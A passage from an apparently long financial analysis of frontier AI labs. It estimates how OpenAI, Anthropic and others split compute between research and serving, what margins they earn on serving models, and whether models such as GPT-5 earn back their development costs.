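| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 26% | Press report and outside estimate |
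| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Reported spending and outside analysis |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press reports of company projections |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $180 million | $38 million | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | $9 million | 5% | Listing documents |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | under $3 billion | under 33% | Share prospectus and an estimate of serving |

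The 2024 figure for OpenAI is based on Epoch AI's estimate of about $5 billion for research compute and a separately reported total, with the rest assumed to have gone to serving. Final training runs made up about a tenth of that research compute, or only around 7% of the whole bill. Research used most of OpenAI's compute, but comparing serving with final training runs alone would suggest that the company spent more than three times as much on serving as on training.

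By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about equally between research and serving. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are outside estimates, but the rise in serving's share is large enough that it is probably real. Even if research had cost only $4 billion in 2024, serving would have made up about 41% of that year's compute spending.

Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on projections the company had made by December, as reported by The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion, training compute of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. That margin means the company would spend the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, on delivering its product. Epoch AI treated all of that as inference, which makes serving about 40% of a $6.8 billion computing bill. If the $2.7 billion included other costs, such as customer support or payment fees, the true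 serving share would be lower.

Anthropic's later filing allows a check on the projected total of $6.8 billion for 2025. Sacra gives compute and infrastructure spending of $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, compared with about $2 billion in the quarter before. That increase is believable for a company growing so quickly, so the projected total was probably close, although this check cannot confirm how the money was divided.

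Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this spending went to research and development, and that by one estimate less than a third went to serving customers. If research took just over half and customers just under a third, about a sixth would remain, some or all of which could have gone to serving free users. Even if everything outside research went to serving, serving would make up less than half of the total, unless Anthropic recorded a large amount of serving under research.

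The two Anthropic figures, 40% for 2025 and under 33% for 2026, don't reliably show a fall in the serving share, because they come from different methods and the 2025 figure may be too high. The 2026 figure is also going out of date quickly, because Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

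MiniMax and Z.ai both spent much more on research than on serving, but they are poor guides to the larger labs. Z.ai, for example, had only $27 million of revenue in the half-year covered. Denain and Wu also point out that Z.ai's research figure covers only payments to outside compute providers. Including the equipment Z.ai owns and uses for research would lower its serving share further.

No comparable split exists for Google DeepMind. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that business both rents chips to other companies and serves DeepMind's Gemini models to businesses. The other half includes DeepMind's research and work for Google's advertising and search. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports most of its shared AI research in a category that cost $16.76 billion in 2025, but that total includes legal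 costs and philanthropy.

### How reliable the figures are

Audited accounts, such as those in the Hong Kong listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai, are the best evidence for totals, but analysts can introduce errors when they reuse the figures. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's research compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for the year to September 2025. The longer period should not have the smaller total, so at least one amount or date must be wrong. The difference is probably too small to change the conclusion that research cost MiniMax far more than serving.

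Anthropic's prospectus is strong evidence for its compute bill because a company can face legal claims over false statements to investors. But US rules let companies include unaudited figures for part of a year, so the first-half total may not have been audited as an annual figure would be. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that its information is incomplete and may change, and that no regulator has judged its accuracy. The estimate that less than a third of the bill went on serving customers is less reliable than the total because it depends on how someone interpreted the company's categories.

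Leaked accounts can be accurate, but they may lack the notes that explain what each line includes. Projections reported in the press may also prove wrong, although by December most of the year's spending has already happened. Leaks about a competitor warrant more caution. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported compute spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, used cheaper chips, or counted its costs differently. OpenAI also had an interest in how its investors saw Anthropic.

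Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's chip fleet in two ways, from its electrical capacity and from its cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the results were equivalent to 1.74 million and 1.64 million Nvidia H100 chips, respectively. For the end of 2024, they were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. Agreement between the methods makes the totals more convincing, but the estimates provide little information about how OpenAI used the chips and don't account for idle time.

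Regular disclosure would be better evidence than any of these. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish their compute split about every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to around 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. A lab under a limit on research would be tempted to report research as serving, while a lab selling shares is tempted to report serving costs as research to make its serving margin look better.

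## Measuring the margin on serving a model

Labs rarely publish what it costs them to answer a request. Outsiders can estimate the cost from the price and speed of the chips, or from what independent companies charge to run similar models. They can then compare the result with the margins reported in filings, leaks and analysts' estimates.

### Estimating cost from the chips

The cost of a token is the hourly rent of the chips divided by the number of tokens they produce in an hour. The rent is fairly easy to find out, but the number of tokens is harder because it depends on how many requests the chips handle at once, how long the conversations are, and how much of the day the chips are busy.

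When memory speed sets the pace, as it usually does in long conversations, an output token costs roughly:

cost = (rent per second ÷ W) × (M ÷ B + K)

Here W is the amount of data the chips can read from memory each second, M is the size of the model, B is the number of requests in the batch, and K is the size of the stored record of one conversation. A bigger batch makes M ÷ B smaller but doesn't change K, because each conversation has its own record.

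Suppose a lab rents 16 chips for $60 an hour. Together they have 4.6 terabytes of memory and can read 100 terabytes a second, and the model takes up 2 terabytes. If they serve 100 requests at once and each takes up another 10 gigabytes, the chips read 3 terabytes to produce 100 tokens, one per request, which takes 0.03 seconds. That comes to 12 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $5 per million.

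| Situation | Output tokens per hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests at once, 10 gigabytes each | 12 million | $5.00 |
| Only 10 requests at once | 1.7 million | $35.00 |
| Longer conversations, 25 gigabytes each | 8 million | $7.50 |
| 100 requests of 10 gigabytes, chips busy half the time | 6 million | $10.00 |

Longer conversations take more time to read, and fewer of them fit in memory. If each conversation takes up 25 gigabytes, 100 of them and the model nearly fill the memory of these chips, so the lab couldn't lower the cost by adding more requests. The formula leaves out the cost of processing prompts. It also allows for only one token per request each time the chips read the model, while many systems draft several tokens and check them together.

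Software changes the cost estimate even more. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports tests in which Nvidia's B300 chip, running the open-weight model DeepSeek R1, produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three software improvements, 8,000 with two of them and 14,000 with all three. At $3.75 an hour, the rent per chip in the example above, the cost would fall from $1.04 to 7 cents per million tokens. But the test used 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. If the token counts include input, the lower figure would be 67 cents per million output tokens.

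SemiAnalysis has pointed out that a company can get almost any price per token from the same model by changing its speed, latency and context length. An outsider who doesn't know these settings or the size of the model can easily make an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten. Such estimates can rule out extreme claims, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a margin of 50% from one of 80%.

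List prices are also a poor guide to revenue, because few customers pay them on most of their tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Nishball and colleagues put their own average at 99 cents per million tokens. Their average was low because their programming work used about 300 input tokens for each output token, and the system could reuse over 90% of the input at a price of 50 cents per million.

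A reuse rate of 91% reproduces their figure. For every million output tokens, the customer pays $136.50 for 273 million reused input tokens, $135 for 27 million new ones and $25 for the output. The total is $296.50 for 301 million tokens, and only 8% of that money is for output. Goedecke counts only output because input is much cheaper to process. That is reasonable for a rough cost estimate, but input tokens bring in most of the revenue from this kind of work.

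### What independent hosts charge

The prices of companies that host open-weight models give a second estimate of serving cost, provided that competition keeps their profits small.

In spring 2026, independent hosts typically charged $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. If Opus 4.7 had cost that much to serve, Anthropic's margin at list prices would have been 65% on input and 86% on output. Goedecke uses an output price of 87 cents, which would raise the output margin to 97%. But that was DeepSeek's own price during a temporary 75% discount, so it is a poor guide to serving costs.

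The two models may also differ greatly in size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 50 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so a comparison with hosts depends on a guess about size. If Opus cost three times as much to run, its margin on output would fall to 58%, and it would make a small loss on new input.

Hosts' prices may also be above or below their costs. Nishball and colleagues say that margins at hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten are widening, which would mean that their prices overstate the cost of serving. PitchBook, however, says that the cheapest tokens on the market sell for less than they cost to serve, with private lenders covering the gap. An analyst can reduce the risk of relying on a below-cost price by using a typical price from several hosts, rather than the lowest, and checking that it has lasted for some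 months. One host may sell at a loss to win customers, but many hosts are less likely to do so for long at about the same price.

### How reported margins have changed

Reported margins are based on what a lab spent, so they don't depend on guesses about model size and chip speed. But most come from leaks or outside estimates, and they don't all count the same costs.

| Lab | Period | Reported margin |
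|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 33% |
| Anthropic | 2024 | −94% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 38% to 40% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Low 60s to over 70% |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | 85% |

OpenAI had aimed for a 46% margin in 2025. According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled that year, and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice when demand was higher than expected.

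The 40% margin for 2024 may be too high. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* puts inference spending at $1.295 billion for the first half of that year. It also reports Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which implies revenue of at least $934 million, less than the inference cost. Actual revenue was probably higher, but even if OpenAI had earned its June rate of $3.4 billion a year throughout the half-year, its margin would have been only 24%. Either the margin was much better in the second half, or these inference figures include costs that the 40% excludes.

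Anthropic's change was much larger. In 2024 it spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to the investor Tunguz. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) puts the margin at 38% in 2025 and in the mid-60s by late May 2026. Elsewhere it gives "low 60%", and Nishball and colleagues, at the same firm, had put the margin at over 70% in early May. The upward trend is clear, but differences of five or ten points between these estimates don't mean much.

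Nishball and colleagues attribute most of the rise to cheaper serving. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25, yet they think its margin on Opus grew because of better software and newer chips. In their tests, Nvidia's GB300 system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the older H100, while each chip cost only about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost about a tenth as much. The tests used an open-weight model, so Anthropic's own savings may differ.

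### Several margins for one company

OpenAI's 2025 margin on serving its models depends heavily on which costs an analyst includes. The company had revenue of $13.1 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.8 billion on inference, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion.

| Costs included | Amount ($ billion) | Margin |
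|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Inference for paying users and Microsoft's share | 7.1 | 46% |
| Cost of revenue in the accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference | 8.8 | 33% |
| All inference and Microsoft's share | 11.4 | 13% |

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the $8.8 billion from the 33% margin, so it can't be used to confirm that margin. Sacra puts inference costs at $8.4 billion, which would make the margin 36%. The $0.4 billion difference could be other costs of delivering the product, such as customer support.

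TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the cost of serving paying users plus Microsoft's share, so OpenAI probably recorded the cost of free use elsewhere. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives 2024 revenue as $3.7 billion. On these figures, OpenAI's margin rose from 28% to 43% in 2025, while its reported gross margin fell from 40% to 33%.

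*OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (Muppidi) reports that OpenAI's internal "compute margin" also rose, from about 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. This margin counts only the cost of serving paying users, so it excludes OpenAI's heavy spending on free users.

Counting the cost of serving free users can also reverse a comparison between labs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*, OpenAI had a better margin than Anthropic on paying users in late 2025, but Anthropic used its total spending on servers more efficiently. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has fewer free users to support.

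The 66% margin shows that OpenAI's paying customers as a group more than covered the cost of serving them. The 33% margin also includes the cost of serving free users, so it is a better measure of how much OpenAI had left for development. OpenAI could save about $4 billion a year by closing the free service, but it would lose advertising revenue and many future subscribers.

Microsoft's share is harder to classify. Sevilla and colleagues leave it out because they see it as dividing profits between the two companies, although they say accounting rules would normally include it in the cost of sales. Leaving it out makes sense when measuring what models cost to run. But OpenAI can't spend that money on its next model, so an analyst studying whether the company can survive should subtract it.

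### Sales through cloud companies

More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Ontiveros and colleagues believe that on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace, Amazon charges Anthropic a fee for the chips and takes a share of the revenue. In their account, Anthropic pays more for this compute than it would under a long contract, but it gains access to Amazon's customers and avoids committing to years of payments.

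Futurum Group notes that Anthropic records the share of revenue kept by cloud companies as a sales and marketing expense. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the request costs $15 to serve. The lab has $65 left however it records the sale, but its margin depends on how it records the $20.

| Way of recording the sale | Revenue | Cost included | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
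| Full price, with the $20 under marketing | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Full price, with the $20 as a cost of serving | $100 | $35 | 65% |
| Only the money the lab receives | $80 | $15 | 81% |

Under OpenAI's old arrangement with Microsoft, the lab would have recorded only about $20 of the $100 and paid nothing for the chips. Its margin would have been close to 100%, but it would have kept $20 instead of $65.

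Anthropic's partners reportedly received $360 million in 2025, about 8% of the company's revenue. Subtracting that amount would lower its margin for the year from 40% to 32%. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the prospectus omits how much Anthropic pays each partner, so outsiders can't make the same correction for 2026 with any confidence. If sales through partners made up 40% of revenue and the partners kept 20% of those sales, subtracting their share would lower an 85% margin to 77%.

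### Checking the 85% estimate

The 85% estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's discussion of Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by 许. Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, uses the same figure in its title.

SemiAnalysis also gave Anthropic a "compute margin" of 41% and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90%. The 41% is probably the share of recent revenue left after paying for all compute, including research. OpenAI uses the same term for a margin that leaves research out, so Anthropic's 41% and OpenAI's 70% aren't comparable. An incremental margin covers only added sales. If a lab's revenue rose from $100 to $200 while its serving cost rose from $22 to $32, its incremental margin would be 90%, but its overall margin would be 84%.

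An 85% margin on second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion would put serving cost at about $1.7 billion. That is 31% of the $5.6 billion compute bill, which fits the estimate of under a third that Downing reports for the first half of the year. The agreement lends some support to both figures, but analysts may have worked out one from the other.

The accounts also allow a rougher check that doesn't depend on either estimate. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter, bringing the half-year total to $16.3 billion. Research and development took more than half of the $8.9 billion compute bill, so everything else cost less than $4.5 billion. Even if all of that went on serving, the margin would have been about 73%. It could be lower only if Anthropic recorded a good deal of serving under research, or if the calculation included costs other than compute.

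The margin can also be checked by comparing revenue and compute costs per megawatt. Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that compute costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. 许 reports that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt used for inference rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. These figures imply a margin of 6% to 38% a year ago and at least 75% to 83% now. Both sets of figures come from SemiAnalysis, so the comparison shows that the firm's estimates roughly agree with one another, but it isn't independent evidence.

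The third-quarter margin is less certain, because $5 billion of the $9.9 billion compute bill was for short-term compute. If serving still took 31% of the bill, the margin on revenue of $17 billion would have been about 82%. If all of the short-term compute was used to serve customers, the margin would have been at most about 71%, and lower if any of the other compute served them too.

Anthropic could resolve most of the uncertainty about its serving margin by publishing how many tokens it serves and what they cost. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report their output, average price and average production cost, as oil and gas companies already have to. They also want a common definition of a token, without which the cost per token would be hard to compare between labs.

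For now, 70% to 85% is a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's 2026 margin before deducting partners' shares. Its accounts are very hard to reconcile with the claim that it sells its models for less than they cost to run.

### What a high margin can settle

A lab with a high average margin could still lose money on some products, and subscriptions are the obvious candidate. According to Sacra, 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. Even if usage had cost nothing to serve, it could have contributed only 79 points of an 85% margin. Subscriptions would have had to contribute the other 6 points, so at least 29% of subscription revenue would have been left after serving costs.

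If the 85% margin covers both usage and subscriptions, subscriptions make money overall, though some subscribers cost more to serve than they pay. A more realistic margin of 90% on usage would put the margin on subscriptions at 66%. If the overall margin were 73%, subscriptions would lose money only if the margin on usage were above 92%.

At an 85% margin, Anthropic would have had about $9.8 billion left after serving its customers in the second quarter. It spent $3.8 billion of that on the rest of its compute, and still had to cover salaries, the share that cloud companies take and other costs. Whether such a surplus is enough to pay for the next model depends on how much that model costs to develop and how long it brings in revenue.

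## Setting a model's earnings against the cost of developing it

A model pays for itself if the money left after serving it adds up to its development cost before a successor or rival displaces it. As a formula:

monthly revenue × serving margin × tenure in months ≥ development spending attributed to the model

The hypothetical lab earns about $8.3 million a month in revenue, and its serving margin of 60% leaves $5 million of that after serving costs. If the lab spent $25 million developing its current model, that model has to remain its main product for five months to recover the development cost.

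Labs rarely publish revenue for each model, so analysts usually count everything the company earned while the model was its main product. To calculate this, they need its average monthly revenue over that period. Labs often quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve and can greatly overstate what a growing company earned over the period. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion but earned about $13.1 billion during the year.

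The serving margin here is the revenue left after serving free users and paying partners their share. A model's tenure runs from its release to the release of its replacement. Attributed development spending is the hardest term to estimate, because research for one model overlaps with research for the next.

### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a lab can make money on every model and still report growing losses. He explained this to Stripe co-founder John Collison in a 2025 episode of the Cheeky Pint podcast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*. In his example, a lab spends $100 million on a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 the lab also trains a $1 billion successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025 while the lab trains a $10 billion model. The losses below are those Dubach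 quotes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*.

| Year | Earned from the last model | Spent on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | nothing | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The pattern follows from two numbers. Let *C* be the cost of the last model, *r* the multiple of that cost it earns, and *g* the cost of the next model as a multiple of the last. The lab earns *rC* and spends *gC* in the same year, so:

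result for the year = *rC* − *gC* = (*r* − *g*) × *C*

Here *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the lab loses $8 for every dollar that the previous model cost. Although every model earns twice its cost, the loss grows tenfold with each new model because each costs ten times as much as the one before.

In 2026 the $10 billion model would earn $20 billion. The year's result would depend on how much the lab spent on its successor.

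| Cost of the next model | *g* | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | −$80 billion |
| $30 billion | 3 | −$10 billion |
| $20 billion | 2 | zero |
| $15 billion | 1.5 | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion |

The lab makes a profit once *g* falls below *r*, even if it keeps spending more on each new model, as the $15 billion case shows.

A single model is profitable if *r* is above 1, while the company is profitable only if *r* is above *g*. A lab whose *r* lies between 1 and *g* is like the coffee chain in the first section, which loses money because it is opening so many shops. If *r* is below 1, slower growth reduces the losses but can't end them. Even if *g* fell to 1, so that each new model cost the same as the last, the lab would lose part of the cost of every model.

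By the end of 2025, the lab in Amodei's example has lost $8.9 billion in total. Its first two models have earned $1.1 billion more than they cost, and it has just spent $10 billion on the third. Whether investors get their money back depends almost entirely on that newest model. Amodei described two ways the growth could end. Models might become too expensive to make larger, leaving a very profitable business. Or they might stop improving, in which case the lab would take a one-time loss on its last big investment and return to its earlier size. If the $10 billion model earned only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the lab would still be $6.9 billion short.

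### What the example assumes

Amodei acknowledged serving costs in the 2025 example but left them out of the arithmetic. They make a large difference because only the revenue left after serving can pay for development. If a model's revenue is twice its development cost, it breaks even at a serving margin of 50% (*r* = 1). At OpenAI's 33% margin for 2025, *r* would be about 0.67, and the model would fail to recover a third of its development cost.

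In February 2026 Amodei gave the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes serving costs. A model that costs $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, while the lab spends $10 billion on the next one. The model makes a $2 billion profit after training and serving costs, but the company loses $7 billion. In the formula, *r* is now 3 and *g* is still 10.

Both versions also depend on customers paying much more for each new model. Dubach questions whether this would continue as costs rise from $100 million to $10 billion, and points out that open-weight models could catch up before a lab has earned its return. In the 2025 example, each model earns revenue for a full year. If the first model earned the same monthly revenue for only four months, it would bring in $67 million, which is less than it cost to develop, even before counting the cost of serving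 it.

The tenfold growth in cost, on the other hand, makes the company's position look worse than it may be. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's research and development spending grew about 2.5 times, from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has historically trained each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the one before, though GPT-5 was an exception. That growth took place over several years and covers only training runs, so it isn't a good guide to growth in total development spending.

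The two multiples also have to cover the same period. If development spending grows 2.5-fold a year and the lab replaces its model every four months, each model costs about 1.4 times as much as the last but has only four months to earn its return.

### What GPT-5 earned and cost

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-documented case. Sevilla and colleagues published their study of it in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their estimate of inference costs and lowering their estimate of marketing costs. The study covers the period from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's on 11 December. Because OpenAI doesn't publish revenue by model, they count all its sales in that period, including those from older models such as GPT-4o.

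They estimate revenue from two reports, one that OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and another that it had reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth between those points, they get an average of about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over the model's tenure. For inference, they start with an estimated $8.8 billion for the whole year and assume that spending rose and fell with revenue. That gives about $4 billion for the tenure, including the cost of serving free users.

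| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff outside research and development | 1 |
| Sales and marketing, without free use | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |

The margin after inference was about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After the other costs in the table, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a central estimate of a loss of 5% of revenue and an interval from a 30% loss to a 10% profit. Microsoft's share of about 20% of revenue would take another $1.2 billion.

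Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on research compute, $4.6 billion on staff, about $1 billion on data, and another $1 billion on other computing and office costs. They assume that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released its o3 model in April. Spending was growing through the year, and about 35% of it, or roughly $5 billion, fell in the nearly four months between that release and GPT-5's launch.

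GPT-5 therefore earned back about 40% of its attributed cost, an *r* of 0.4. Several inputs are rough, especially the split of staff time between research and running the product, but even a 45% margin would have left only $2.7 billion. The development figure may also be too low. The audited accounts Zitron reports show $19.18 billion in development spending for the year, and if 35% of that fell before the launch, GPT-5's share would be $6.7 billion.

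### How long GPT-5 would have needed

At $2 billion over four months, GPT-5 earned $0.5 billion a month after inference. It would have taken ten months to earn $5 billion at that rate. In general:

break-even tenure = development spending ÷ (monthly revenue × serving margin)

The table holds revenue at $1.5 billion a month and varies the margin. The 13% row uses OpenAI's 2025 margin after inference costs and Microsoft's share. The 70% and 85% rows use the low and high ends of the range estimated for Anthropic in 2026.

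| Serving margin | Months to earn $5 billion | Months to earn $6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 26 | 34 |
| 25% | 13 | 18 |
| 33% | 10 | 13 |
| 45% | 7 | 10 |
| 70% | 5 | 6 |
| 85% | 4 | 5 |

GPT-5 would have needed a margin of about 83% to earn $5 billion in four months. Doubling the margin halves the time a model must stay in service to recover its development cost, so a lab with an 85% margin can replace its models far more often than one with a 33% margin.

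A constant rate is a simplification. If OpenAI's revenue had kept tripling every year, GPT-5 would have reached $5 billion in about eight months. But much of that growth would have depended on OpenAI releasing better models, and a single ageing model is more likely to lose revenue.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures this loss among developers who buy inference. It finds that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its initial rise and falls by 96% in its first year. The paper attributes the decline to rivals' releases and finds that the share falls faster when rivals improve faster and when buyers care more about capability.

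Suppose a model starts by earning $0.5 billion a month after inference costs, and its earnings halve every twelve weeks. It would earn only about $2 billion in total, however long the lab kept selling it, and so would never recover a development cost of $5 billion. If the whole market tripled each year, the total would rise to about $3 billion. ChatGPT subscribers probably switch less readily than developers do, so this rate of decline is a harsh assumption for OpenAI. But a break-even tenure of ten months can be far too optimistic when revenue falls quickly.

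### Which spending belongs to a model

The result for GPT-5 depends on counting four months of research as the cost of developing the model. Sevilla and colleagues say there is no clearly correct way to choose this figure. The true cost may have been higher, because OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1, probably contributed to GPT-5, or lower, because some of the research done for GPT-5 will also help later models.

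These two corrections largely cancel out. Suppose half of each four months' research benefits the current model and half benefits the next one. GPT-5's development cost would then include $2.5 billion of the $5 billion spent in the four months before its launch, plus half of what OpenAI spent in the four months before that. Sevilla and colleagues assume that development spending grew 2.3 times a year, so the earlier period would have cost about $3.8 billion, half of which is $1.9 billion. GPT-5's total would be $4.4 billion, which is below $5 billion only because spending was growing, and is still more than twice what the model earned.

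Counting only the final training run would reverse the result. OpenAI spent about $2.9 billion on research compute in the months before the launch, if that spending followed the same pattern as the rest. If GPT-5's final run took 9.6% of that, the share Denain and Wu found for 2024, it cost about $0.3 billion, and the model earned back seven times as much. But that would leave more than $4 billion of research spending not counted against any model. An analyst can move development costs from one model to another, but the costs of all the models should add up to what the lab spent.

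Failed experiments belong in the cost of developing a model. If a lab tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one works, that idea cost $100 million to find, because the lab couldn't have known in advance which one would work. Epoch AI notes that people often call the experiments before a big training run "derisking runs". They reduce the chance of wasting a much larger sum on the big run, so even an experiment that fails can save the lab money.

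An analyst can exclude spending on research for unrelated products if they also exclude the revenue from those products. MiniMax, for example, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video models. A comparison of its language models' earnings with their development cost should exclude both that revenue and the spending on video research. Sevilla and colleagues include all of OpenAI's revenue in their GPT-5 figures, so they are right to include all of its development spending for the period.

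Several releases may also share one pretrained model. On the discussion site LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 has the same base as Opus 4.0. This is a guess about something Anthropic hasn't disclosed, but the answer could greatly change how profitable each model appears. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on a base model and $200 million on each of three versions of it, and each version earns $500 million after the cost of serving it. If the lab charges the whole cost of the base to the first version, that version loses $300 million and the others make $300 million each. Together, the three versions cost $1.2 billion to develop and earn $1.5 billion. The combined result is more useful because the lab could not have made the later versions without the base.

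The same problem arises in deciding when a tenure ends. Sevilla and colleagues treat GPT-5.1 as part of GPT-5's tenure but GPT-5.2 as a successor, because it had more recent knowledge and reportedly a new architecture. When they include GPT-5.2, earnings after inference costs rise by about $2 billion, to about $4 billion by early March 2026. Developing it probably took at least two more months of research, which would raise the total development cost to over $7 billion. The share of that cost earned back would rise from 40% to at most 57%. They thought the family might break even with three more months of sales, although at February's rate of about $0.7 billion a month it would take a little over four.

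*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* separates development spending into two assets with very different lifespans. Version capital is tied to a particular model. Reusable research knowledge would last longer, so a lab could reasonably spread its cost over several models. But according to the paper, no developer discloses how much of its spending is version capital. Until one does, an analyst can test a model under several rules for allocating development costs and see whether the result changes. GPT-5 does not earn back its development cost under any rule here that accounts for all of OpenAI's research.

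### A lab that earned its money back

Anthropic expected expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, including $2.7 billion to deliver its product, according to Epoch AI. The remaining $7 billion is probably more than Anthropic spent on development because it also covers marketing and administration, although it leaves out depreciation.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and serving costs of probably no more than $4.5 billion. That leaves at least $11.8 billion, about 1.7 times the whole $7 billion. Subtracting perhaps $1.3 billion for cloud partners would lower the multiple to 1.5.

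This calculation leaves out research in early 2026, some of which must have gone into the models Anthropic sold in that half-year. A stricter version would charge those models for all the research compute from that period, including work on models not yet released. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its entire compute bill by about $7.4 billion, slightly more than the $7 billion from 2025, so the models would still have come close to breaking even before salaries and partners' shares.

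The difference from GPT-5 comes from both the margin and revenue growth. *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. Anthropic had developed its models when it was a much smaller company, then sold them to a much larger market. A lab can't expect such growth every year, so a multiple from this period is a poor forecast of later multiples.

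### When a loss-making model is worth building

Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because an unprofitable model can still attract customers and persuade investors to fund its successor, which may earn much more. The research behind the model also remains useful. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which accumulated $32.5 billion in losses over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023.

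For this to work, *r* must eventually rise above 1, meaning that a later model earns back more than it costs. With revenue tripling each year and development spending growing 2.3 times, *r* would grow by about 30% a year if margins and tenures stayed the same, and would rise from 0.4 to 1 in between three and four years. A higher margin or longer tenures would shorten that time, but *r* would never reach 1 if spending grew as fast as revenue and margins and tenures didn't change.

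Uber's example shows that investors may wait a long time for profits, but not that they are right to wait. A lab has a stronger reason to build an unprofitable model if it would otherwise lose most of its customers, because the model's value then includes the revenue it protects. That can justify building one more model, but a lab that reasons this way every time could keep losing money on each one.

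### How growth in compute uses up the margin

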